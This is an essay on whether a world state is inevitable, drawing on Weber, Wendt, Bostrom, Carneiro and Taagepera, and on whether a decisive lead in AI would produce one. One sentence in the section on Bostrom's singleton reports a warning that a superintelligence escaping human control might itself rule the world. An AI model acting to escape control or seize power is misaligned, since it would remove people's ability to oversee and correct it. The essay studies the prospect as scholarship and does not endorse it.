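# Is a World State Inevitable, and Would AI Dominance Bring One About?

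## What an AI-led unipolar world and a world state would be

A world state is a single organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence over the whole world. None has ever existed. Roughly two hundred sovereign states divide the land among themselves, and no authority above them can enforce rules on them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the absence of a common ruler rather than chaos. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and live at peace for long stretches. Political thinkers have long disputed whether anarchy is permanent, and a few theorists have concluded that it must eventually give way to a world state.

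AI has made the dispute fairly concrete by raising the question of whether the system of sovereign states would end if the United States or China gained an overwhelming lead in AI. People usually have in mind a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across almost all such tasks. Some also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, so that a small head start could widen quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state which gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. They also quote President Donald Trump's claim, "WHOEVER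 WINS AI, WINS!" It is less clear whether the winner would gain the obedience of other governments or abolish them.

### Hegemons, empires and states

Unipolarity is a system of sovereign states in which one is far stronger than any other. It is still anarchy, because nobody has the right to give the weaker states orders. They may defer to the strongest state on most things, but they keep their own armies and courts. The strongest state is a hegemon if it also sets the main rules for the others, such as those on trade, while leaving them sovereign. An empire takes final authority away from other societies and rules them from outside. An empire that covered the planet would therefore end anarchy, which a hegemon does not, but it would not be a world state if its subjects saw its rule as nothing but force.

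That last condition comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) that a state can be defined only by its characteristic means, not by its aims. For him, a state exists where a community successfully claims to be the only rightful user of physical force in a particular territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state allows. Legitimacy in this sense means that people believe the state's claim is rightful, so a government can be legitimate and still quite unjust. Weber traced this belief to tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader or confidence in the law.

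In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the American political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) applies this definition to the whole planet. He excludes groups that hold their monopoly solely through coercion, such as armed gangs, but accepts that subjects have at times regarded monarchies, communist states and even charismatic dictatorships as legitimate. He thinks the present system would have to change in three ways before a world state existed.

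States would have to form a universal security community, in which they expect to settle their disputes peacefully and no longer routinely see one another as physical threats. That would remove the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Because some member might still turn to crime, states would also need universal collective security, with every member acting as though a threat to one were a threat to all. Finally, they would need a universal supranational authority, which is a procedure for making binding and legitimate decisions about the use of their common force. This authority would end their sovereignty by making cooperation compulsory. Without it, they could still belong to a federation of the kind Immanuel Kant preferred, whose members remain sovereign.

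Wendt's world state could be fairly limited. It would not need a single army, because national armies could carry out enforcement for it, and it would not need one leader with the final say. Culture, economic policy and local politics could remain under national or local control. In 2003 he thought the European Union was already not far from meeting the requirements for its own region. The historian Campbell Craig was less impressed, pointing out in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that the Union's members still made their own decisions on defence and that it had no power to stop Britain, then a member, from taking part in the Iraq war.

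A dominant AI power would meet some of these requirements better than others. It could perhaps provide something like collective security on its own by defeating any aggressor. But its superior force would not stop other states from fearing it or give them a reason to regard its decisions as legitimate.

### From a technical lead to a world state

A technical lead, unipolarity, a decisive strategic advantage and a world state are different things, and none of the first three has to lead to the next, although people often talk as though each does.

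The United States has a technical lead in AI, but this has not made the world unipolar. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes of maintaining that lead but describes the race, in *The AI Balance of Power*, as a contest between the United States and China. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, also sees two competitors, with the rest of the world having little say. A lead may fail to grow into dominance partly because knowledge leaks. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that does better when it spends more computing power on an answer. Merely announcing o1, with a graph of that relationship, made similar systems much easier for others to build. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, notes that AI could outperform the rest of humanity put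 together and still give nobody a strategic advantage if different parties controlled its many copies. Economists of technology would expect rivals to catch up in time, but the research organisation RAND raises the view that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in letting the leader entrench itself permanently.

After the Cold War the world was unipolar, with the United States far stronger than any other state, but the United States had no decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used that term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", or a lead large enough to dominate all rivals combined. Craig observed that no American president could be sure that a first strike would destroy every enemy nuclear weapon. A state that can still retaliate after a first attack has a second-strike capability, and can use it to deter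 a much richer enemy. So even a state past the majority threshold, the point at which it holds more than half of all usable power, might be unable to dictate to a nuclear rival.

Some definitions of a decisive strategic advantage are stricter. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the holder be able to sustain its position indefinitely, and leaves open whether any state could gain such an advantage.

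A state that did get that far might choose not to rule the others. Forethought considers a country whose economy outgrows the others until it produces more than 99 per cent of world output, without using aggression or breaking any international norm. The other governments would remain sovereign, though poorer by comparison and perhaps unable to resist. The late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, may be a precedent. Walker, following Bostrom, treats that monopoly in *Superintelligent takeover* as a chance at world domination that the United States passed up because of human scruples, though it is disputable whether a handful of early atomic bombs would have been enough.

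The leader could also use such an advantage without governing other states. Under what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the dominance doctrine, it would forcibly stop every other AI programme and so make its own position permanent. Other states would lose control of one technology, though the most important one, and would still run their own schools, courts and police. The leader would look more like a hegemon with a veto over AI development than a world state.

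A world state does not have to begin with one country far ahead of the rest in AI or anything else. Governments could in principle agree to pool their armed forces, much as European governments have pooled other powers.

### Bostrom's singleton

Writers on AI often describe the outcome as a "singleton" rather than a world state. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. In Grace's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, the agency must be strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems, such as arms races.

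Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not require legitimacy. A democratic world republic would be both a singleton and a world state, but a dictator who ruled the planet through surveillance and terror would head a singleton that, by Weber's criterion, was not a state. The definition also includes things that are hardly governments, such as a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers reward one another and enforce it. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach, though that case is remote.

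So an argument that AI would let one actor block every challenger is, at most, an argument for a singleton. An argument for a world state must also explain why the ruled would accept the ruler. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and mind-control technologies could make a singleton perpetually stable. If only the belief in a ruler's right matters, as it does for Weber, then a belief that the ruler has implanted might count. It would not be enough under Wendt's argument, because he expects a lasting world state to recognise all its members as equals, which Weber's definition does not require. The ruler also need not be a state or a person. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself stand at the top of the hierarchy.

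### Inevitable, probable or conditional

Someone who predicts a world state may mean one of three things, each of which requires different evidence: that it will come whatever anyone intends, that it is likely because history has been heading that way, or that it would follow if a particular technology arrived.

Wendt means the strongest of these. He leaves the route and the date open. He guesses that a world state will take one or two hundred years to form, but says his theory doesn't depend on the guess. He compares the process to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. Wars and long delays therefore don't refute his theory, but a permanently stable arrangement short of a world state would.

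Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long movement from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. Such a trend can stop, and he suggests that cryptography might work against it by making central control harder.

According to the same note, a singleton is a plausible outcome if one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that, in the extreme, almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or person. These claims could hold even if Wendt's whole theory were wrong, and they leave open whether such a breakthrough will happen. If a country conquered the world with AI, that alone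 would not prove Wendt right, because his theory also requires its subjects to come to accept its rule.

Realists hold that anarchy forces states to look after their own security. Kenneth Waltz, whom Wendt treats as their spokesman, expected anarchy to perpetuate itself. Realists also expect states to balance, by arming or allying to stop a stronger state from dominating, so they would expect an AI leader to provoke resistance.

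Liberals think that international institutions, economic interdependence and democratic government can bring cooperation and peace under anarchy. On this view, a world state is unnecessary, though peace lasts only as long as these conditions do.

Constructivists hold that states' identities and interests develop through their dealings with one another and can change. Wendt, a constructivist, argues that people and states want recognition, meaning treatment by others as independent subjects with rights, as much as they want safety, and that under anarchy the struggle for recognition leads to a world state. His argument explains events by the outcome they lead to, and he concedes that almost all social scientists regard such explanations as illegitimate.

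### The idea since 1945

Dante imagined a world government, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* links the idea's modern revival to empire, new technology, economic globalisation and two world wars. The idea came closest to practical politics just after 1945. Craig recounts how Albert Einstein, the university president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson called for an immediate world state because they believed nothing less could prevent a third world war fought with atomic weapons. As late as 1950, a US Senate subcommittee was considering motions urging the Truman administration to adopt world federalism.

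By then the prospects for world government were already poor. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic weapons, had failed in late 1946, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would entrust its safety to a world government while other sovereign states had the bomb or could soon get it. Serious discussion had largely ceased by the mid-1950s. Around 1960, however, even the realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, though neither could say how to create one when the two superpowers would never agree to it.

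Academics returned to the subject of a world state after the Cold War, partly because of problems such as climate change and terrorism, which each government has an incentive to leave to others. Much of the new writing concerned "global governance", the gradual strengthening of existing institutions, which would let states keep their armies. Wendt and the political scientist Daniel Deudney both thought this too weak to restrain a great power bent on war. Deudney's book *Bounding Power* proposed a small, decentralised world republic. He argues that smaller political units have always merged once technology made the violence between them unsustainable, and that it would be surprising if the planet as a whole were an exception. But he denies that this merger is inevitable, because he thinks states may choose to tolerate anarchy even though it will eventually lead to nuclear war.

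## Conquest and more destructive weapons as forces for consolidation

A good deal of history supports Deudney's claim that smaller political units have always merged. For most of the past, people lived in independent bands or villages. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, cites a 1978 estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the number of independent communities grew with the world's population until about 1000 BC, when there were some 600,000. Fewer than 200 sovereign states exist today.

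Two material forces could explain the decline in the number of states, even if nobody wanted a larger state for its own sake. Conquest gives the winner land, taxpayers and soldiers, which make its next conquest easier. More destructive weapons can leave a small state unable to protect its people, who then need a larger state to protect them.

### How conquest builds larger states

In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro explains why he came to doubt that farming led to states more or less automatically. Archaeologists once thought it did, because surplus food freed some people to become potters, priests and officials. But the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whom Carneiro first visited in 1953, got more food per unit of land or labour than the Incas did. Yet they lived in a single self-governing village of about 145 people, while the Incas ruled some ten million.

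War alone could not explain why kingdoms formed in Peru and not in Amazonia, since villages fought one another in both places. Carneiro argued that the outcome depended on whether the losers could leave. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could move away and clear new fields that were about as good. On the coast of Peru, people farmed narrow river valleys shut in by desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley had filled up, the losers had to stay and submit. Villages became chiefdoms, and stronger chiefdoms took over weaker ones until some valleys had a single king. Carneiro calls this confinement circumscription and also finds it along the Nile, the Indus, and the Tigris and Euphrates. Where there was no desert, crowding by other villages could have the same effect, but it took longer.

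The whole inhabited world is now rather like a Peruvian valley, because a defeated people can no longer move to empty land and found a new country.

A conqueror must also be able to use what it wins. The ruler of Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now the US state of Georgia, left defeated chiefs in office because it was convenient. By 1560 one of the subject chiefdoms had stopped paying tribute, and the ruler had to ask visiting Spaniards to help bring it back under his control. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, replaced local chiefs with his own brothers and sons, who were more loyal.

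How quickly a conqueror can become dominant depends on how much of what it captures it can use. Suppose there are ten equally strong states, and one of them can use everything it captures. After one conquest it is twice as strong as any neighbour, and after five it has six-tenths of all power, more than the other states combined. If garrisons and revolts instead use up nine-tenths of every gain, the state is only 10 per cent stronger than its next victim after one conquest, and it must conquer eight of the other nine before it is stronger than what is left. In either case, two or three neighbours could stop it early on by joining forces. Qin in China and Rome around the Mediterranean got past that stage, but many other would-be conquerors did not.

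Political scientists have also simulated this process on computers. In *Machiavelli in Machina* (1977), Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka divided an imaginary world into hexagonal states, which attacked neighbours they believed to be weaker and took territory when they won. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll built on this model in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), varying the rules by which states chose their enemies and allies. Lars-Erik Cederman, in a 1994 article and then in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), mixed predatory states with others that fought only in self-defence. In these simulations, one state could conquer all the others, but several could also survive, depending on the rules and on which states happened to win the early wars. Cederman found that defensive alliances and strong defences did not reliably prevent a takeover, contrary to what most realists would expect.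 This is possibly because strong defences also keep small states small, so the first predator to break through faces no rival of its own size.

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) compared a simulation with the actual spread of large societies across Africa and Eurasia. In the model, war favours societies whose institutions can hold large numbers of people together, and it grows more intense as military technologies such as cavalry spread. The model explained 65 per cent of the variance in the historical data, but only 16 per cent without the spread of military technology. This is good evidence that war helped to build large states, but it doesn't show that they keep growing until only one is left.

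### Projecting the trend to a single state

If the number of independent units has been falling for three thousand years, a curve fitted to the counts can be extended to estimate when only one will remain. Carneiro's 1978 curve reached one around the year 2300. He was more cautious about the date in an interview published with the 2005 lecture, where he still called the trend irresistible but said that a world state, "if it happens", would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Another anthropologist, Raoul Naroll, had estimated in 1967 that there was a 50 per cent chance of a world state by 2200, assuming, among other things, that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union.

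A plain count of states gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. Taagepera, an Estonian political scientist, therefore uses an "effective number", which gives large states more weight:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

Here A is the world's total land area, excluding Antarctica, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the individual states. If four states held 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, N would be 3, because the smallest state has little effect on N. If one state held all the land, N would be 1. In 1995, when there were about 200 states, N was 24.

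Taagepera measured states and empires in historical atlases from 3000 BC onwards and fitted the curve N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), where N is the effective number of states by land area and t is the year AD. On this curve, N falls by about 0.19 per cent a year, halves roughly every 365 years and reaches one around 3800. A similar curve based on population reaches one around 4300. A state that held all the land would also hold all the people, so the two curves should reach one at the same time. Taagepera found that they did so in about the year 4000 if both were adjusted slightly.

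Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used data on political integration in 289 archaeological traditions. They found that integration had risen along a quadratic curve over the past 12,000 years and concluded that a world state would likely appear by AD 5000.

Taagepera returned to the subject in a 2024 book with Miroslav Nemčok. In one chapter, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, they updated the effective numbers of states. In another, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, they extrapolated the largest state's share of the world. Taking all four series together, they arrived at about the year 4600.

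| Projection | Series | Single state by about |
|---|---|---|
| Carneiro (1978) | Number of independent units | 2300 |
| Taagepera | Effective number, by area | 3800 |
| Taagepera | Effective number, by population | 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number, by area | 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number, by population | 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Largest state's area | 4400 |
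| Taagepera and Nemčok | Largest state's population | 5300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Political integration in archaeological cases | 5000 |

The early counts behind such dates are largely guesswork. Carneiro put the peak at 600,000 political units in 1000 BC, but by 2005 he had revised it to half a million in 1500 BC. Taagepera started from about a million units before the first states, each with a territory that a person could walk across in two hours, but allowed that the effective number might have been ten times smaller. In *More People and Yet Fewer States*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) mention only tens of thousands of tribes and states. All these figures are far above today's 200 or so states, so the number has almost certainly fallen, but how quickly it fell is much less certain.

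Extending a curve by two thousand years magnifies small differences in its rate. At 0.18 per cent a year instead of 0.19, Taagepera's original area curve reaches a single state around 4000 rather than 3800. The historical values also lie as much as a factor of ten above or below the curve, which is equivalent to about 1,200 years either way. At the early end of that range, a world state could appear briefly around 2600.

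The forum post *One World Government by 2150* plots the size of the largest election held up to each point in the past five centuries. The record number of voters has doubled about every 30 years, reaching 642 million in India in 2024, and would match the world's population around 2150 if it kept doing so. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they measure the size of elections, so they are little evidence that countries will annex one another.

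The population figures are a bigger problem for the projections than any of this. Measured by population, the effective number of states had fallen to about 5 by AD 100, and Taagepera concedes that it has been essentially stationary since. It reached 5 again after 1800 but had risen to 15 by 1995, when the fitted curve would give about 6. So for nearly two thousand years states have mostly been consolidating land, much of it steppe, desert and tundra. The British Empire owed its record size partly to the Australian desert and the Canadian north. States have now claimed nearly all such places, and any further growth must come at the expense of another state.

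Taagepera also admits that nobody has yet quantified the causes of the trend. The largest states grew in three jumps, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, and he links these to changes in how far a government could reach. The first jump came with cities and specialised occupations. The second came when Persia learned to control distant governors, partly by sending messages through relay stations. In the third, the compass and eventually the telegraph helped hold the European empires together. If growth depends on better control over distance, the date of a world state depends on when the next such technology arrives, which an average over five thousand years cannot predict. A breakthrough in AI might bring a world state much earlier than any date in the table, while the curve may flatten out if no comparable advance occurs.

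Large empires have not become more durable in five millennia. The median one kept more than half its greatest size for only 130 years, and those that grew faster tended to shrink sooner. A country that conquered the world quickly would still have to hold its territory for longer than that to create a lasting world state.

### More states since 1945

The number of states has risen sharply since the Second World War. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945, 99 by the end of 1960 and 193 from 2011. These figures exaggerate the increase a little, because some older states joined late, such as Japan in 1956 and Switzerland in 2002. But most of the new members were former colonies, or pieces of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Taagepera's weighted measure also rose. By area, the effective number of states was at its lowest ever, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest.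 It had risen to 19 by 1990, and reached 24 after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Defenders of the long trend regard this as a small setback. In earlier periods the break-up of great empires raised the effective number back to almost 1,000. Taagepera calculates that it would stay below 30 even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a paper on the sizes of cities and states since the Bronze Age, argues that decolonisation has partly masked continuing growth in scale. Its evidence is the growth of international organisations and the succession of ever larger leading powers, from the Dutch to the British to the Americans, though this shifts the subject from states to hegemons.

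The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch thinks the change since 1945 may go deeper. In a short review of Taagepera and Nemčok's book, he complains that it overlooks the new norm of territorial integrity. Governments used to accept that the winner of a war could keep what it had taken, but since 1945 they have largely refused to. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially in that time, and Gleditsch expects more splits than large expansions. If he is right, conquest no longer builds ever larger states, and we can infer little about the future from a trend that depended on it. The norm could break down, particularly if one state became so strong that the others' refusal no longer mattered.

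Consolidation may also now happen by consent. Carneiro denied this, saying that societies "never voluntarily give up their sovereignty". Barry (2012), in *Political Integration without Warfare*, agrees that conquest or the threat of it is the usual route, but notes that communities sometimes unite because a neighbour threatens to subjugate them. Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, asks why the average population of a nation grew only modestly in the twentieth century, despite plenty of war and growing pressure on resources. One possible answer is that conquest will resume later. Graber finds some support for another, that fear of war led states to give up a little autonomy to the League of Nations and then the United Nations. In a regression on eleven observations, one per decade, voluntary federation rose closely with population density. But almost anything that grew during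 the century would have done the same, and joining the United Nations requires a state to give up very little. The European Union is a better example of voluntary integration, though it is still incomplete.

### Weapons that outgrow the state

A strong state could absorb weak ones against their will by conquest. According to the argument from weapons, even strong states have a reason to want a larger authority as weapons become more destructive.

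John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, argued in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) that new weapons seemed to be undermining the territorial state as they had once undermined the castle. In the Middle Ages a castle or a town wall gave its inhabitants real protection. Gunpowder ended that, because cannon could batter down the old walls. Only rulers with large revenues could afford many cannon or the new fortresses that resisted them. Territorial states took over the job of protection, defending whole countries at the frontier. Bombers, and then nuclear weapons, could go over the frontier and kill the people behind it. If people had obeyed the territorial state because it kept them safe, it seemed to have lost its purpose. By 1968, however, Herz was writing that the territorial state might last after all.

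In 1947 the American writer James Burnham drew the harsher conclusion that the atomic bomb would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with an absolute monopoly on nuclear weapons (cited in Jebari and Adler, 2025, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*). A single state could impose such an empire on the others, so the empire would not need the legitimacy that Weber's definition of a state requires.

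The general argument, which Deudney calls "nuclear one-worldism", is that nuclear weapons let even a small state destroy a large one, so no state can protect its people by its own strength. Every state would then be safer if it gave up its weapons to a common authority, much as individuals leave their protection to the police.

Gunpowder is an imperfect precedent for this. It reduced the number of independent powers in Europe but left several large states, which went on fighting one another for centuries. It also consolidated states largely through conquest. A king with cannon could take a castle and keep the lands around it, but a state that attacks a nuclear power may lose its own cities and find nothing worth having in the enemy's. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have therefore strengthened the motive for a world state while closing off conquest, which is how most large states have formed.

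Wendt expects weapons to keep getting more destructive because he thinks anarchy itself tends to produce such weapons through the security dilemma, since each round of arming leaves all sides able to do more damage than before. On this account, the atomic bomb was not a historical accident, and anarchy slowly becomes intolerable. Wendt also takes from Deudney the point that modern technology has increased both the cost of war and the size of territory that one government can run. Kant had rejected a world state partly because the technology of his day ruled it out, and Hegel had not expected war to become too costly to bear.

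The tendency is real, but states have sometimes resisted it. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in recent years, without a world government. The competition that produced the hydrogen bomb also produced missile submarines, which make a surprise attack less tempting because they are so hard to find. Wendt's argument depends on the danger growing faster than states' ability to manage it, and the nuclear record so far is not enough to tell whether it will.

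### Deterrence and the missing sovereign

Nuclear one-worldism relies on an analogy with an argument Thomas Hobbes made in 1651. He argued that people without a ruler are all in danger, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, so they have good reason to submit to a common power. Hobbes did not think kings had to do the same, because their subjects could work in peace behind the frontier while the rulers kept watch on each other. Nuclear weapons appear to remove this exception, because they make even a great power as vulnerable as a person without a ruler.

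The philosopher Gregory Kavka objected in the 1980s that deterrence makes anarchy between nuclear states bearable. A state with a second-strike capability can retaliate after an attack, as a murdered person cannot, and its enemies know this. Nuclear powers have fought border clashes but have never used nuclear weapons on one another. Unless AI or some other technology takes away the ability to retaliate, states are much safer than individuals in Hobbes's state of nature, and so have less reason to give up their independence.

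This is less reassuring the further ahead one looks. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance over a century would be about 63 per cent. At a tenth of that annual risk, it would be under 10 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure. Jebari and Adler do a similar calculation with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century, from all causes. If the risk stayed at that level every century, the chance over a thousand years would be 84 per cent. So anarchy might be bearable for any one government and still be very dangerous for the species. But governments rarely plan for a thousand years, and some would reasonably fear that a world state might become a tyranny nobody could escape.

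Kavka also objects that a rational need for a common power does not create one. Even if every government agreed that they would be safer if all of them handed over their weapons, the first to do so would be at the mercy of the rest, and each would want to know who would command the new force. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard such a handover is to arrange even when the danger is obvious. I find no good reply to this objection within the argument from weapons alone. A world empire of Burnham's kind would not need consent, but it would have to defeat or intimidate states that could retaliate.

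### Restraints without a world state

Deudney agrees with the one-worlders about the danger but rejects their remedy, because a central government that held all the world's nuclear weapons would itself threaten everyone. In Jebari and Adler's summary, he instead proposes that states demobilise, separate and slow down their means of destruction. For example, they could store warheads far from missiles, so that preparing an attack would take days and others could see it coming. Control systems would require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could use the weapons. Some deterrence would remain, but no single government or official could start a nuclear war.

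Jebari and Adler describe this as a republican and federal arrangement that would end anarchy, because even the strongest states would depend on it for their security. It would not be a world state, since nobody would have a monopoly of force. Enforcement would be difficult because a state that secretly kept a few missiles ready to fire would gain most when all the others had dismantled theirs. The restraints would therefore have to come with thorough inspection and leave the other states enough time to respond. This is still a smaller demand on governments than dissolving their armies, and it avoids some of Kavka's problem, because each state can disarm step by step as its rivals do.

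In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Deudney and Singh extend the case for mutual restraints to superintelligence. The nearest equivalent to separating warheads from missiles might be a rule that several governments must consent before anyone trains or uses a system above a certain level of ability. Inspectors could count advanced chips and visit large data centres, much as they count missile silos. But a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy, so it would be harder to track than a warhead. The incentives to accept limits may also be weaker. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their weapons when each could already destroy the other, but a country that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive strategic advantage might prefer to build it first.

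## Wendt's argument from the struggle for recognition

Wendt accepts both of Kavka's objections to the argument from weapons. Another problem is who would control the controllers. If governments handed their weapons to a world police force, its members would be armed, and nobody above them would protect them from one another. A stronger force could watch over them, but its own members would face the same problem.

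Wendt concludes that destructive weapons cannot produce a world state while governments remain self-interested bargainers, as most theories assume they are. People's sense of who "we" are would also have to expand to include everyone. He thinks the desire for recognition drives this change, and the growing destructiveness of war keeps states from resisting it forever.

### Explaining a process by where it ends

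Wendt's explanation is teleological, meaning that it starts from the outcome. A puppy does not try to become a dog, but an account of its growth would be incomplete without the adult dog. Wendt thinks the same is true of international politics. He denies that this requires the future to cause the present, and relies instead on two influences that work at the same time.

The first is self-organisation, in which many local decisions add up to a pattern that nobody planned. Wendt's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation. It starts with an all-white neighbourhood whose families differ in how many black neighbours they will accept. A few leave when the first black family arrives, more leave after the second, and the neighbourhood ends up entirely black, although almost none of the white families objected to living in a mixed one.

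The second influence runs from the whole system to its parts through boundary conditions, which limit what the parts can do, as DNA does in an organism. In world politics, these conditions are the absence of a common authority and the beliefs states share about how they may treat one another. Waltz had argued similarly that anarchy eliminates states that fail to balance, whether or not any government understands why.

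A system may eventually settle into a lasting pattern, which theorists call an attractor. An attractor can be a cycle, a chaotic pattern, or a fixed point, where the system comes to rest like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. For Waltz, the international system's fixed point is continued anarchy, and for Wendt it is a world state. In Wendt's account, earlier arrangements are like dents in the side of the bowl, where the marble can stop for a time. Each arrangement solves one problem but leaves another that eventually dislodges the system. This continues until the system reaches an arrangement with no internal problem serious enough to end it.

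The comparison with an organism is weaker than it looks, because biologists know that puppies become dogs from watching many of them do it, whereas there is only one world political system and it has not finished developing. Wendt admits this and points to indirect evidence: Carneiro's falling count of independent communities, the formation of existing states, and computer simulations. In *To the Pacific?*, a review of a book on Wendt and his critics, the political scientist James Keeley adds that the comparison ignores how many organisms die before reaching adulthood.

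Wendt allows that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could stop a world state from forming, so by "inevitable" he means inevitable unless some outside shock intervenes. But a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation would be a product of anarchy itself, not an outside shock, because on Wendt's own account anarchy keeps producing more destructive weapons. He gives no reason why a world state must form before such a war breaks out.

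In a draft of January 2003, Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years, which he thought made the subject relevant to policymakers. The version published that December says "100–200(?) years". *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt 2015), the transcript of a talk, keeps the same range. The theory does not determine how fast the process moves, so the guess has no better basis than the projections that put a world state thousands of years away.

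### Thin and thick recognition

To recognise someone, in Wendt's sense, is to accept limits on how you may treat them and to accept that you owe them reasons if you exceed those limits. People want recognition partly for their own safety, since others may kill an unrecognised enemy at will. But Wendt, following Hegel, thinks they also need it to have a particular identity. Nobody can be a teacher without students who treat them as one, or a citizen without fellow citizens. People risk their lives in wars and revolutions, which would be hard to explain if they cared only about staying alive.

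Thin recognition is the legal status of an independent person or state, and it is the same for everyone who has it. Thick recognition is respect for what makes someone special, such as virtue, success, the rank of a great power or being God's chosen people. A seat at the United Nations gives a country thin recognition, but a government that wants the world to admire its civilisation may never be satisfied. A world state could leave that desire unsatisfied as long as it guaranteed thin recognition and made people pursue the thick kind without violence, as most states already do at home.

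The next step is more doubtful. Wendt holds that when two parties recognise each other, they also become a "we", at least in regard to their shared status. The European states that recognised one another's sovereignty in 1648 did so for selfish reasons, but they came to see themselves as members of one society, with rules they would defend together against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. Greenhill (2008), in *Recognition and Collective Identity Formation in International Politics*, checked this step against research in social psychology, which supports the idea that people need others' recognition to form an identity. But much of the experimental work on group loyalty does not support the claim that recognition then merges separate groups into a larger one.

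This is a serious problem for the theory, because without a common identity, states could respect one another's rights indefinitely and never want a common government. Experiments on small groups can't show how several centuries of dealings change nations. But Wendt needs a common identity to form everywhere, and his main example is a group of states that defined themselves partly against outsiders.

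### Why unequal recognition is unstable

Many people would like to receive recognition without giving any. Hegel's story of the master and the slave is meant to show why this fails. The master forces the slave to acknowledge him, but he doesn't value the slave's opinion, so the acknowledgement means nothing to him. He could get the recognition he wants only from someone he regards as free and equal.

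Wendt's other reason is that people who lack recognition are harder to rule. They obey half-heartedly, so their rulers must watch and coerce them, which takes more resources than ruling people who think the government is legitimate. He admits that unequal societies have often lasted a very long time. The people at the bottom may value their lives more than their standing, or may have learned to think they deserve no better, and even those who want to rebel find it hard to organise. He claims only that the wish for recognition persists despite these obstacles and eventually undermines any order that denies it.

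The argument about the resources needed to keep people down seems the stronger of the two. A master who finds his slaves' esteem worthless can get esteem from other masters without freeing anyone, as slaveholders did in Rome and the American South. If so, the instability of unequal rule depends mostly on how many resources it takes to keep people down, and that can change.

### Four kinds of anarchy

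Wendt applies these ideas to relations between states and describes five stages, the first four of which are forms of anarchy. The order is logical rather than strictly historical, so the world could skip a stage or return to an earlier one.

In a system of states, no state recognises any other, and each regards the others as enemies without rights. A much stronger state conquers its neighbour, while evenly matched states keep arming and fighting until one gains an advantage or both are exhausted and agree to leave each other alone. Better weapons make the fighting more destructive and so give both sides more reason to agree. Agreement benefits both sides, because they can spend the money that went on fighting each other on other things, including conflicts with third parties. Wendt offers this as a simplified account of how Europe reached the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

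The result is a society of states, in which governments recognise one another's sovereignty but not one another's citizens. States may still fight over a province, but not to destroy one another. These limited wars become more expensive as weapons improve, and soldiers have less reason to die in them. A soldier whose nation faces destruction is defending his own standing in the world, but it is less clear what he gains by dying for a border district when everyone already accepts that his country exists. Wendt expects people to press their leaders until states give up war with one another. He leaves open whether this requires democracy, which matters because a dictator can ignore such pressure for years.

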